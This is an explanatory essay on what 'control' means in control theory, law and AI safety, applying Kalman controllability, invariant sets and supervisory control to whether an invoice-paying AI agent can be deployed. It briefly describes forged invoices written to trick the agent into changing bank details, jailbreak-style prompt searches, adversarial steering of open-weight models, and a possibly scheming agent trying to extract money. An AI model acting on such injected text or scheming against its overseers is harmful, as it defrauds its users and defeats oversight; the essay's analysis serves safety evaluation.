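# What "control" means in engineering, law and AI safety, and which sense could be a condition of deployment

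## What a claim of control says

Control, in the ordinary sense, is the power to make something go the way one wants. People speak of control when a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, when an employer tells staff how to do their work, when a driver keeps a car on an icy road, and when a company trains and runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The word is now applied to AI in laws, company policies and public statements, many of which call for advanced AI to stay "under control". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about AI developers that delegate their own research to AI, quotes a description of AI alignment as "the work of ensuring that these systems reliably remain under human control". To check whether a particular system fits that description, one must first know which kind of control it refers to, and the fields that have used the word longest use it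 in different senses.

In engineering, control is associated with machines that correct themselves. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, defined control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it similarly, as managing a system's behaviour to get a desired outcome, "even when faced with disturbances or uncertainties". Niven's military definition (2023) is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, which the commander keeps even when orders cannot get through. For the management writers Anthony and Govindarajan, control is the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategy. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collected these definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*,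 and complain that writers on AI rarely define control.

### Six blanks to fill in

A complete claim of control specifies six things: who controls, what they control, over which outcomes, against which disturbances, how reliably, and for how long. "The driver is in control of the car" specifies only the first two. The *controller* is the person, organisation or device that acts on a system to bring about or prevent some outcome. A *disturbance* is anything affecting the system that the controller does not choose, whether chance, a fault or an opponent.

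The first blank matters because control is relative to its holder. When a bank freezes a customer's account, the bank gains control of the money and the customer loses it, so whether "the money is under control" is true depends on whose control one means. Chin and colleagues add that control comes at different levels. A finance director may lose track of one payment and still control the year's budget.

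People who agree on who the controller is can still disagree about what needs to be controlled. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared two online forums whose members discuss AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Members of r/openclaw talked about permissions, resource limits and how to contain failures. Members of r/moltbook worried about who is responsible for what an agent posts, and whether anyone should treat the agent as an authority. Both forums were discussing human oversight, but their concerns call for different controls, such as a spending limit for r/openclaw and a label reading "written by AI" for r/moltbook, and neither control would address the other forum's concerns.

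Nobody controls every disturbance that acts on a thing. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, gives the example of a footballer who bends a free kick into the goal with the help of the wind. The player controls the kick without controlling the wind, because the player knows roughly what the wind will do. In a gale the same player might have little or no control of the ball, so a claim of control has to describe the disturbances under which it holds.

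In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd measures a person's control by how often they get within a stated distance of what they intend, across a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances. He imagines a hopeless baseball player, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but few people would say he controlled the ball, because he could not do it again if the pitch came in an inch higher. A darts player who aims at the bullseye 100 times might hit it 11 times, land within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. The player's degree of control is then 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success.

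That measure depends heavily on how the circumstances are chosen. A success rate is informative when chance picks them. An opponent who picks them will look for the 18 throws that missed by more than five inches and try to bring about more like them. The average is therefore of little use against an opponent, and the worst case the opponent can bring about is much more informative.

The last blank, duration, is behind a long dispute over weapons that select and attack targets after launch, with no human able to override them. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that the people who launch such a weapon can control it by fixing its targets and operating limits beforehand. Wood's opponents want a human who can intervene while it runs. Some of this dispute goes away once each side specifies when the control applies. The commander can change everything before launch, but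 only the limits already chosen remain afterwards. The two sides still disagree about whether those limits are enough, which is a question about weapons rather than the meaning of "control".

Chin and colleagues argue that describing control in terms of a controller and a thing controlled hides the question of who sets the goals. They prefer to define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without mentioning control *over* anything. That may well be the better definition for asking whether humanity is in control of its future. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system may go into use, because whoever decides needs to know what the controller can make that system do.

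### Dennett's general definition

The best-known general definition of control comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. A controls B if and only if A can "drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants". A system's *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next; for a car, these include its position, speed and direction. The definition covers only B's normal range of states, so a driver can control a car even though it cannot fly.

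*What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for project teams at the British Ministry of Defence, splits Dennett's definition into two conditions. The controller must have intentions about the state or behaviour of the thing, and must be able to bring that state or behaviour about, which includes knowing how. The card borrows a case from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), in which a device has an unlabelled off switch. Of two users with the same device, only the one who knows about the switch controls it. The card also describes an unmarked dial that lets a user choose left or right but not how far. This gives "bare control", which would probably not be good enough to rely on.

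The condition about intentions is hard to apply to a thermostat. Dennett thought that a controller must have desires, or something like them, and a thermostat has only a temperature that somebody else chose. A strict reader would say that the person controls the room by means of the thermostat. Engineers call the thermostat a controller anyway, and the definition of *controller* above includes it, because the difference doesn't matter for most machines. It might matter for AI. If a system has something like aims of its own, the system could be the one that gets "whichever state A wants".

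Dennett's definition fills three of the six blanks: A is the controller, B is the thing controlled, and B's normal states are the outcomes. The word "can" leaves the other three open: how often A can drive B where A wants, against what opposition, and until when. The definition is also stricter than many practical purposes require. The operators of a chemical plant need to keep it out of a handful of dangerous states, but they don't need to be able to put it into every state it might normally occupy.

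### Ability, exercise, right and responsibility

Dennett defined control as an ability. In ordinary speech, "control" can also mean the use of that ability, the right to use it, or responsibility for the results. A good deal of confusion about AI comes from switching between these meanings.

A person can have the ability to control something without exercising it, as in Wood's example of an office thermostat. Wood sets it to 72°F and goes back to work. The thermostat then turns the heating and the air conditioning up and down all day without further instruction, and Wood holds that it remains under his control throughout. In other cases a person goes through the motions of control without having the ability. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats by Roff and Moyes (2016), describes a person who presses a "fire" button whenever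 a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Roff and Moyes deny that this is human control in any substantive sense, even though the weapon fires only when the person presses the button. Their case matters for AI because the easiest safeguard to add to an automated process is a person who clicks "approve".

A right of control is different from both the ability to control something and the exercise of that ability. A car thief can drive the car and is driving it, but has no right to. The owner, left standing on the pavement, has the right to drive the car but cannot drive it.

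People most often confuse control with responsibility. The debate over autonomous weapons produced the principle of "meaningful human control", which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states as the demand that humans remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" the relevant decisions. The "thus" is often fair, but not always. Someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away has no control of the stone while it is in the air, but is still responsible for the broken glass. If a police dog that its handler has trained and cared for well acts out of character because of a change nobody could have expected, the handler was in charge of the dog but has done nothing wrong. The law separates control and responsibility further, since it can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not at fault.

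Showing that a company is responsible for an AI system does not show that anyone at the company could stop it.

### AI agents, misalignment and deployment

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can take actions such as sending messages, running programs, moving files or spending money, whereas earlier systems only produced text for a person to read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. It also reports that responsibility for the risks is spread over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can make an agent safe alone. When someone claims that an agent is under control, it is therefore seldom obvious who controls it.

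An agent that directs its own activity can still be controlled. Wheeler points out that one can do this by controlling the circumstances the agent responds to, provided that it responds in predictable ways. That condition is hard to meet with present AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the leading developers have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend is called *misaligned*, and misalignment is also hard to detect. The same paper reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misalignment among the things that make *loss of control* more likely. Definitions of this policy term vary, but it refers to a situation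 in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Control and alignment are separate matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that a system perfectly aligned with its developer's intentions stays controllable, and that an unaligned one might also be controllable if the safety measures around it are sufficient, though researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system. The first claim seems too strong if "controllable" is meant to cover every kind of disturbance, because a fraudster could still trick a well-meaning agent into sending money. The paper also notes that alignment with the developer can reduce the user's control, since the agent may refuse an instruction that conflicts with its training.

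*Deployment* is the release of a system or the start of its use. A company that sets an agent to work on its own research has deployed it, even if the public isn't involved. A *condition of deployment* is a requirement that someone must show the system meets before it is deployed. If the requirement is only "control", with the blanks left empty, they have nothing definite to show.

### An agent that pays invoices

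Suppose a company buys an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares each one with the company's orders and delivery records, and instructs the bank to pay. An outside developer trained the model and can update it. A clerk in the finance department watches recent payments on a screen and can press a button to suspend the agent. The invoices come from strangers, some of whom are dishonest, and an invoice may contain text written to trick the agent into changing a supplier's bank details. The agent itself might also be misaligned without anyone knowing.

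"The company is in control of the agent" could mean many things here. A testable claim would be, for example, that the clerk can stop any payment to an unapproved account, despite forged invoices and software faults, in all but a stated fraction of cases, for as long as the bank holds payments before releasing them. Replacing the clerk with the developer, or the forged invoices with a scheming agent, would make it a different claim that needs different evidence.

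Five specialists who came to inspect the agent would each have their own question about control:

- A control theorist, looking for *state controllability*, would ask whether some series of inputs exists that could move the agent from any state to any other in finite time.
- A system-safety engineer, looking for *constraint enforcement*, would ask whether a controller can keep the payments within stated limits whatever invoices arrive and whatever breaks.
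- A functional-safety assessor, looking at *operator controllability*, would ask how likely the clerk is to prevent a loss once the agent starts paying the wrong people.
- A lawyer, looking for a *right of control*, would ask whether the company has the authority to direct how the agent does its work, whether or not it ever uses that authority.
- An AI safety researcher, looking for *adversarial control*, would ask whether the safeguards would prevent an unacceptable loss even if the agent were deliberately trying to get the money out.

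## Controllability in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and chemical reactors. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman complained that engineers had made great progress in building controllers but still understood control itself only superficially. He wanted to know which properties of a system determine whether any controller could steer it, and the first one he defined was controllability. The word has a different meaning in car safety standards.

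Kalman called a state controllable if some input takes the system from that state to zero, its resting state, in finite time. The broader version in general use today, which Gilbert (1963) quotes from another of Kalman's papers, requires that for any two states, some input takes the system from the first to the second in finite time. A machine that resets itself to zero at every step, whatever the input, meets only the first definition, because it always reaches zero but no input can take it anywhere else. The two definitions agree for the examples below, and *state controllability* means the broader one.

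### The rank test

The simplest systems to analyse are linear ones that move in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, u(t) is the input, and B describes which parts of the state the input acts on directly. Starting from x(0), the system reaches A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1) after two steps. The controller can't change A²x(0), which is where the system would end up with no input. It can add multiples of the columns B and AB, and each further step contributes one more column, first A²B, then A³B and so on.

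The controller can therefore reach every state exactly when the columns of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] point in n independent directions, which means the matrix has rank n. Kalman (1963) gave the test in this form in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*. The matrix can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of A (the Cayley-Hamilton theorem), so later columns add no new direction. For the same reason, a controllable system can make any transfer between states in at most n steps (Stanford University lecture notes).

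A cart on a straight track has position and velocity as its state. The rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so without any input, the position grows by the velocity at each step and the velocity stays the same. The cart has a motor, and an input of u adds u to the velocity. Then B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. To move the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10 in two steps, the controller has to solve u(0)·(1, 1) + u(1)·(0, 1) = (10, 0). The solution is u(0) = 10 and u(1) = −10, so the motor adds 10 to the velocity in the first step and subtracts 10 in the second.

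Now the cart has no motor and sits on a long board. The controller can slide the board along the ground by u at each step but cannot touch the cart, so the input changes the cart's position but not its rolling speed. Then B = (1, 0) and AB = (1, 0), so the matrix [B AB] has rank only 1. The controller can put the cart at any position, but a cart that starts out rolling at a speed of 3 will keep that speed forever.

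### Limits on effort

The rank depends only on A and B, so it is the same for a powerful motor and a weak one. If the motor can't change the velocity by more than 1 per step, the two-step trip to position 10 is impossible. Six steps are still too few, since three pushes forward and three back bring the cart to rest only at position 9. Seven steps are enough if the motor pushes twice, lets the cart coast for three steps and brakes twice. The cart then passes through positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 before stopping at 10.

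Engineers therefore check the effort separately. Lecture notes from UC Berkeley (2020) work out how to move a vehicle 1,000 metres in two minutes, divided into 1,200 steps. The solution that uses the least effort keeps the torque within 2,000 newton metres in either direction, which a real vehicle could manage. The vehicle also passes the rank test with only two steps, or a fifth of a second, but by the same equations that trip needs about 500 million newton metres.

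A weak motor only makes the cart take longer to control, but a limit on the input can make it impossible to control a system that runs away by itself. Consider a number that doubles at every step before the input is added, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with inputs between −1 and 1. This system passes the rank test. From 0.9, an input of −1 at each step brings the number to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a smaller input then brings it to zero. From 1.1, the same input of −1 gives 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and so on upwards, and no permitted input can bring the number back. Kalman stated the general result: under a limit on the input, the parts of a system that do not grow by themselves stay controllable from anywhere, but the growing parts are controllable only from within a bounded region. Anyone who relies on intervening after an AI system has started to go wrong should want to know where that region ends, which the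 rank test does not show.

Some inputs also work in only one direction. *Classical controllability*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a quantity that the controller can raise or leave alone but never lower, so it can never go from 1 back to 0. The invoice agent from the previous section has such inputs. The company can tell it to send a payment, but once the money has reached a fraudster's account, no instruction to the agent will bring it back.

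### Observability and stabilisability

A controller also needs to know what state the system is in. Kalman called this property *observability*. A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs for a finite time can work out its whole state. The cart with the motor is observable with a position sensor, because readings of 3 and then 5 show that it was moving at 2, but not with only a speedometer, because no series of speed readings will reveal where the cart is. The test is similar to the one for controllability. The matrix with rows C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ must have rank n, where C is the row that picks out the measured quantity. For the position sensor, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), which gives rank 2, while for the speedometer both are (0, 1), which gives rank 1.

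Kalman later showed that every linear system splits into four parts, according to whether inputs can affect them and whether outputs reveal them. Someone who feeds test signals into a system at rest and records the outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, balanced so that from the outside it behaves like a plain resistor, although magnetic flux and electric charge are changing inside it. People mostly test language models in the same way, by giving them inputs and reading the outputs. Kalman's theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because it covers only linear systems, but it is hard to see why such tests would reveal more of a far more complicated system.

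Full controllability is often unnecessary. A system is *stabilisable* if every part that would not settle down by itself is controllable. The cart on the board is not stabilisable, because its rolling speed never dies away and the controller can't change it. Replacing the lower-right entry of A with 0.5 adds friction that halves the speed at each step. The columns B and AB are still both (1, 0), so the rank is still 1 and the cart is still uncontrollable, but a controller can now stabilise it. If the cart starts at position 0 with a speed of 8, the controller slides the board back by 8, then 4, then 2, and so on, which holds the cart in place while friction slows it down. After ten steps its speed is below 0.01.

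The matching property for outputs is *detectability*, which requires only that the outputs reveal every part that would not settle by itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) explains that an engineer whose system is stabilisable and detectable may be unaware of part of what happens inside it, and unable to influence that part, but knows that it is stable. The engineer knows this because A is written down, and nobody has an equivalent of A for a large AI model.

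### What the property leaves out

State controllability means that a suitable input exists. Anderson points out in the lecture notes *Controllability* that the input may still be unknown. For linear systems, anyone who knows A and B can use a formula to compute the input that makes any given transfer with the least energy. The result is only as good as the model, and Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, list an accurate model and a free choice of input among the critical assumptions behind results of this kind.

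The definition doesn't mention who supplies the input either. Suppose the cart has two motors, controlled by two people who want different things. Each of them, acting alone, could drive the cart anywhere. But if the motors are equally strong and one person can foresee the other's pushes, that person can cancel them all and keep the cart from moving. The cart is still completely controllable in Kalman's sense, although the person whose pushes are cancelled has no control of it. The basic theory doesn't model an opponent, or even disturbances such as gusts of wind. Gilbert explicitly set disturbances aside.

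Controllability also places no condition on the path. The cart reaches a velocity of 10 on its two-step trip, which might throw out its load, and never exceeds 2 on the seven-step trip, but both count as transfers from 0 to 10. Keeping the state within limits throughout is a different property with its own theory. A system that can reach a state also can't necessarily stay there. The cart can pass position 10 at a velocity of 5, but one step later it will be at 15.

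### Prompts as inputs

A language model continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The text a person supplies is the *prompt*, and it is natural to treat this as the input u. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much that input can affect the output.

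They defined the state as the whole sequence of tokens so far, so it grows as the model writes, whereas the cart's state is always two numbers. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They ruled out the trivial case in which the controller types the desired output. Since nobody can check every possible output, they defined a statistical version. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a set of test cases if, for all but a fraction ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the target output.

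Bhargava and colleagues built their test cases from passages in Wikipedia articles, 8 to 32 tokens long in the largest experiment. For each passage, they chose a target token and looked for a short prompt that would make the target the model's most likely next token when placed before the passage. They used their own method to search for prompts of up to three tokens. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used an algorithm that other researchers had already used to write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce text its developers trained it to refuse.

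When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, a search for a prompt of ten tokens or fewer that would produce it succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). The success rate was at least 85% for targets among the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, but only 46% with Falcon-7b for targets drawn evenly from the model's whole vocabulary. Among the tokens in this last group that could be reached, the original rank had almost no bearing on how long a prompt was needed, and in some cases four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. A model's low probability for an output is therefore poor evidence that nobody can make the model produce it.

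These models are old and small, and the experiment covers only one token of output, while a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds. The percentages are also lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single attention layer, the component in which the tokens of a text influence one another. If the passage already moves the layer's output far enough from the target, no prompt of k tokens can bring it back, and the distance required grows in proportion to k. The theorem doesn't cover a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations in between.

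A few months earlier, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had taken a more abstract approach in *Taming AI Bots*. They defined a space of meanings and proved that a chatbot is controllable within it under conditions that they believe today's models largely meet. They concluded that an adversary could steer such a bot towards any state.

### Formal tests of 2025 and 2026

Some later work stays close to Kalman's algebra. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the rank condition and related measures to Mamba, a model whose core updates a hidden state in roughly the form Ax + Bu. High controllability there means that the incoming tokens strongly affect the model's internal numbers, which falls short of being able to choose what the model writes. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) studies what can be reached in finite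 time by a much simplified version of the Transformer, the standard design for language models.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of behaviour. They treat the model as a black box and a conversation as a control process in which the user makes a request, sees the result and gives feedback. To find out which results are reachable from one opening, they divide the possible results into N bins, run m conversations with randomly chosen requests and record which bins the results land in. If m is at least N and at least log(δ/N)/log(1−p), then with probability at least 1−δ the sample includes every bin that a random conversation reaches with probability p or more. For ten bins, with δ and p both at 0.05, this takes 104 conversations. They repeat the process from many openings and keep the bins reached every time, which gives an estimate of the *controllable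 set*, the results reachable from nearly any opening.

In the main experiment, the user asked for a story with a formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the story missed the target, the user told the model whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. The models had five turns. With no example stories in the first request, none of the three models could cover the whole range, and all leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, from at least 90% of openings and at 95% confidence, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target despite this explicit feedback.

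On other tasks, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number, or a string of a given length, but image generators did badly. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best generator was typically off by about 3.5, and control over where an object appeared was even worse.

"Covering the full range" means that each level of formality can be produced by some request, even if it isn't the request that names that level. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, coverage rose steadily with size, but the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. A model that ignored the request and picked a formality at random would miss by 0.33. A user who wants a particular kind of story from such a model may have to find the right request by trial and error.

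Model size seems to help less when the measurement includes changes the user didn't request. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that even strong models change other qualities of a text besides the one the user asked about, and that neither larger nor newer models meaningfully reduce the total error. Reading difficulty and formality, for example, tend to move together. This resembles the cart on the board, where one input can't set two quantities independently. The finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who measured one quality at a time, but it suggests that their scores overstate how controllable the models are in real tasks, which nearly always have several requirements.

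Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) suggest in *Controllable AI* that a regulator or standards body could require certificates from such tests before deployment, instead of using them for audits afterwards. They argue that an ordinary benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions that developers can game, while a certificate has a stated confidence and known conditions under which it can fail. They cite the formality result for Gemma3-4B without examples, where the controllable set covers barely half the range after five turns, and describe the rest of the range as provably unreachable.

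That description is too strong. The theorem covers only results that occur with probability p or more when requests come from the distribution the tester chose. It doesn't cover a strange prompt that almost nobody would type, which is the kind Bhargava and colleagues found so effective. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different prompts of ten tokens, so a hundred random conversations would almost certainly miss any particular one. Amo Alonso and Pavone also write that these certificates hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". But Cheng and colleagues, whose paper Amo Alonso co-wrote, list as a limitation that the guarantees do not carry over if the tester changes the distribution of inputs, the scoring program or the openings.

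The certificates can still help ordinary users. If sampling shows that normal requests rarely make a model answer informally, a company that needs informal answers should buy a different one. But Cheng's team tested only small language models, and the results vary so much between tasks that they are weak evidence about the strongest models in use at the end of 2026.

### A model that anyone can steer

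Much of this literature treats more controllability as better. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a review of the field, hope for controllable models that are as trustworthy as electromechanical machines. But a language model that always wrote exactly what its user asked for would get full marks on all the behavioural tests above, because every output would be reachable from every opening. It would also write a forged invoice, or working instructions for a nerve agent, for anybody who asked. Training the model to refuse those requests would lower its score, because its users could reach fewer outputs. A rule that demanded high controllability by every user would therefore penalise developers for adding safeguards.

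Researchers who build steering tools are aware of this. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines a technique that changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. The technique can make a model flatter its users less or more, so the experiments cover both directions, and the paper cautions that "controllability should not be conflated with alignment". *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents a toolkit of such methods and acknowledges that they can expose a model to misuse, depending on who controls it. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), alignment techniques that make an AI system follow people's intentions can also increase the risk from people with bad intentions, by an amount that depends on who gets to use them.

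A defender of the control-theoretic approach can answer that the mathematics allows a better requirement, with a separate reachable set for each controller instead of a single one. The people responsible for the system should be able to reach the outcomes they need, such as stopping it, and nobody should be able to reach the unacceptable ones. Cheng and colleagues take a step towards this when they suggest dividing outputs into safe and unsafe and estimating which ones adversarial inputs can reach. The change is sound, and it removes the absurdity of penalising refusals.

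Showing that a system meets the repaired requirement is much harder. An inspector can show that the company can stop its invoice agent by finding one input that works and trying it. But to show that no stranger can make the agent pay a fraudster, the inspector has to rule out every message a stranger might send, which neither searching nor sampling can do. The two kinds of input are also difficult to separate, because the company's instructions and the text of a forged invoice reach the model in the same sequence of tokens.

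The separation is harder still for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's internal numbers) for anyone to download and modify. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes authorised from unauthorised steerability and finds that when well-meaning operators can steer such a model towards safer behaviour, malicious users can often use similar methods to steer it the other way. The paper argues that if very capable open-weight models stay this steerable, the main danger might be large-scale human misuse rather than "uncontrollable AI". Withholding the weights is the only widely used way to reduce unauthorised steerability while keeping authorised steerability high, but outsiders can still try to steer the model with prompts.

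## Control as keeping a system within safe limits

*Constraint enforcement* is the ability to keep a system within stated safe limits despite disturbances. It is enough for operators who only need to keep a chemical plant out of its dangerous states. It doesn't require the controller to be able to reach most states, as state controllability does, but it adds the requirement that the system stay within its limits at every step, under continual disturbances.

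### Invariant sets

A set of states is a *robust controlled invariant set* if, from every state in it, the controller has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance in an assumed range. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) defines it this way. The controller can find such an input again at each step, so a system that starts in the set can stay there forever.

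Consider a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and 10:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u + d

The input u is the amount a pump adds or removes, up to 1 unit per step. The disturbance d is whatever rain, leaks and other users add or remove during the same step, and the controller has to set the pump before d is known.

Suppose first that d is never larger than 0.5 in either direction. If the level is 10, the pump removes 1, and the next level is between 8.5 and 9.5. If the level is 0, the pump adds 1, and the next level is between 0.5 and 1.5. The pump can stay off when the level is anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5. The range from 0 to 10 is therefore invariant, and the pump can always keep the tank from overflowing or running dry.

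If d can be as large as 1.5, the level can rise by 0.5 at every step even when the pump removes its maximum of 1. The level can therefore rise past the top of any bounded range, so no bounded range is invariant, and a taller tank would only delay the overflow.

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) describes a general way to check whether the limits contain an invariant set. The method computes the states from which the controller can guarantee to stay within the limits for one step, then for two steps, and so on. These sets of states never grow, and if they become empty, there is no invariant set. With disturbances up to 1.5, the tank is safe for one step from levels between 0.5 and 9.5, for two steps from levels between 1 and 9, for eight steps only from levels between 4 and 6, and for nine steps from no level at all.

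It helps if the controller can see the disturbance before it acts, and *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) has a separate definition for that case. A pump that sees the disturbance first can hold the level at exactly 5 against disturbances of up to 0.5, whereas one that doesn't needs a band at least 1 unit wide. Against disturbances of up to 1.5, however, seeing them first keeps the level within its limits for only two more steps.

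A system can be within its limits and already be unable to avoid breaking them. For example, the cart from the previous section has a motor that can change its velocity by at most 1 per step, and its track ends at 10. At position 6 with a velocity of 2, it can brake and stop at 9. At position 6 with a velocity of 3, it reaches 9 with a velocity of 2 even if it brakes, and then runs off the end. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) explains that systems like these have a largest invariant set, which contains all the others. The faster cart is outside that set, although it hasn't broken a limit yet. An inspector who checks only that an AI system is within its limits today could likewise miss that it can no longer be kept within them.

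### Events that the controller cannot block

Many systems change through separate events, such as the arrival of an invoice or the release of a payment. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of control for these systems in the 1980s. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) calls the controller a *supervisor*. It watches events as they happen and can prevent some of them, called controllable events, but not uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down.

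A rule is a set K of permitted sequences of events. Let L be the set of sequences that can physically happen, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and K̄ the set of all permitted sequences together with their beginnings. A supervisor can enforce the rule only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

If events so far have followed the rule and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the sequence must still follow the rule after that event. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) describes this as the impossibility of being "pushed" outside K, the set of event sequences the rule allows. The rule "the machine must never break down" doesn't meet this condition, because the machine's user can't block a breakdown.

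When a rule can't be fully enforced, there is always a largest part of it that can be, although this part may be empty. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, connected by one-way and two-way doors that each serve only one of the animals. The supervisor has to keep the animals out of the same room, and it can close every door except one of the cat's. It has to act before the cat and the mouse are on opposite sides of that door, because by then nothing can stop the cat. The least restrictive solution lets only one animal out of its room at a time, so when one leaves, the supervisor shuts the other in.

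The company with the invoice agent cannot enforce the rule "no fraudster ever withdraws our money" once a payment has reached the fraudster's account, because the withdrawal is an uncontrollable event. It has to enforce a stricter rule earlier, such as "no payment leaves for an unapproved account". *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one. If the bank could recall a payment before the fraudster could withdraw it, the company might be able to enforce the original rule.

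The condition does not depend on how likely an uncontrollable event is. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) says that such events may occur by chance or through the system's own "volition", and the test is the same in both cases. It is therefore well suited to an AI system whose intentions nobody knows. The test is difficult to apply at scale, since ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. It is harder still when the supervisor observes only some of the events, because it must then allow for everything that might have happened unobserved. In that case, a single best solution may no longer exist.

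Like Kalman, Ramadge and Wonham call their property "controllability", but theirs concerns staying within a set of behaviours rather than reaching states. Even within their field, the word has several definitions. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (2025) found only two others that imply Ramadge and Wonham's original definition in every context it examined.

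### Requisite variety

In both theories, control depends on whether the controller has a good enough response to each disturbance. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses it needs. He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the regulator wins if the outcome in that cell is acceptable.

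Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses, and no response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome against at most one disturbance, so three responses can produce it against at most three. Nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In logarithms, this is

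V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V, the *variety*, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety". It follows from counting the cells of a table, so no new invention can get round it.

A clerk with one button may be able to control an AI agent that can do thousands of different things, because one response may work against many disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler can serve whisky, gin or sherry to a guest who may be Mr A (who drinks sherry or wine), Mrs B (gin or brandy) or Mr C (red wine, brandy or sherry). Gin suits Mrs B and sherry suits either man, so two drinks are enough for three guests. Ashby's more general version of the law allows for responses that work against more than one disturbance. A button that stops all payments is the extreme case, since it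 has the same result whatever the agent was about to do.

The button also stops honest payments. To block the frauds and still pay the company's suppliers, the clerk has to tell thousands of invoices apart and respond to each correctly, and then the law does become a serious obstacle. A simple controller can enforce a crude limit on a very complex system, as long as the people who rely on the system can tolerate frequent stops.

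### Accidents in which nothing fails

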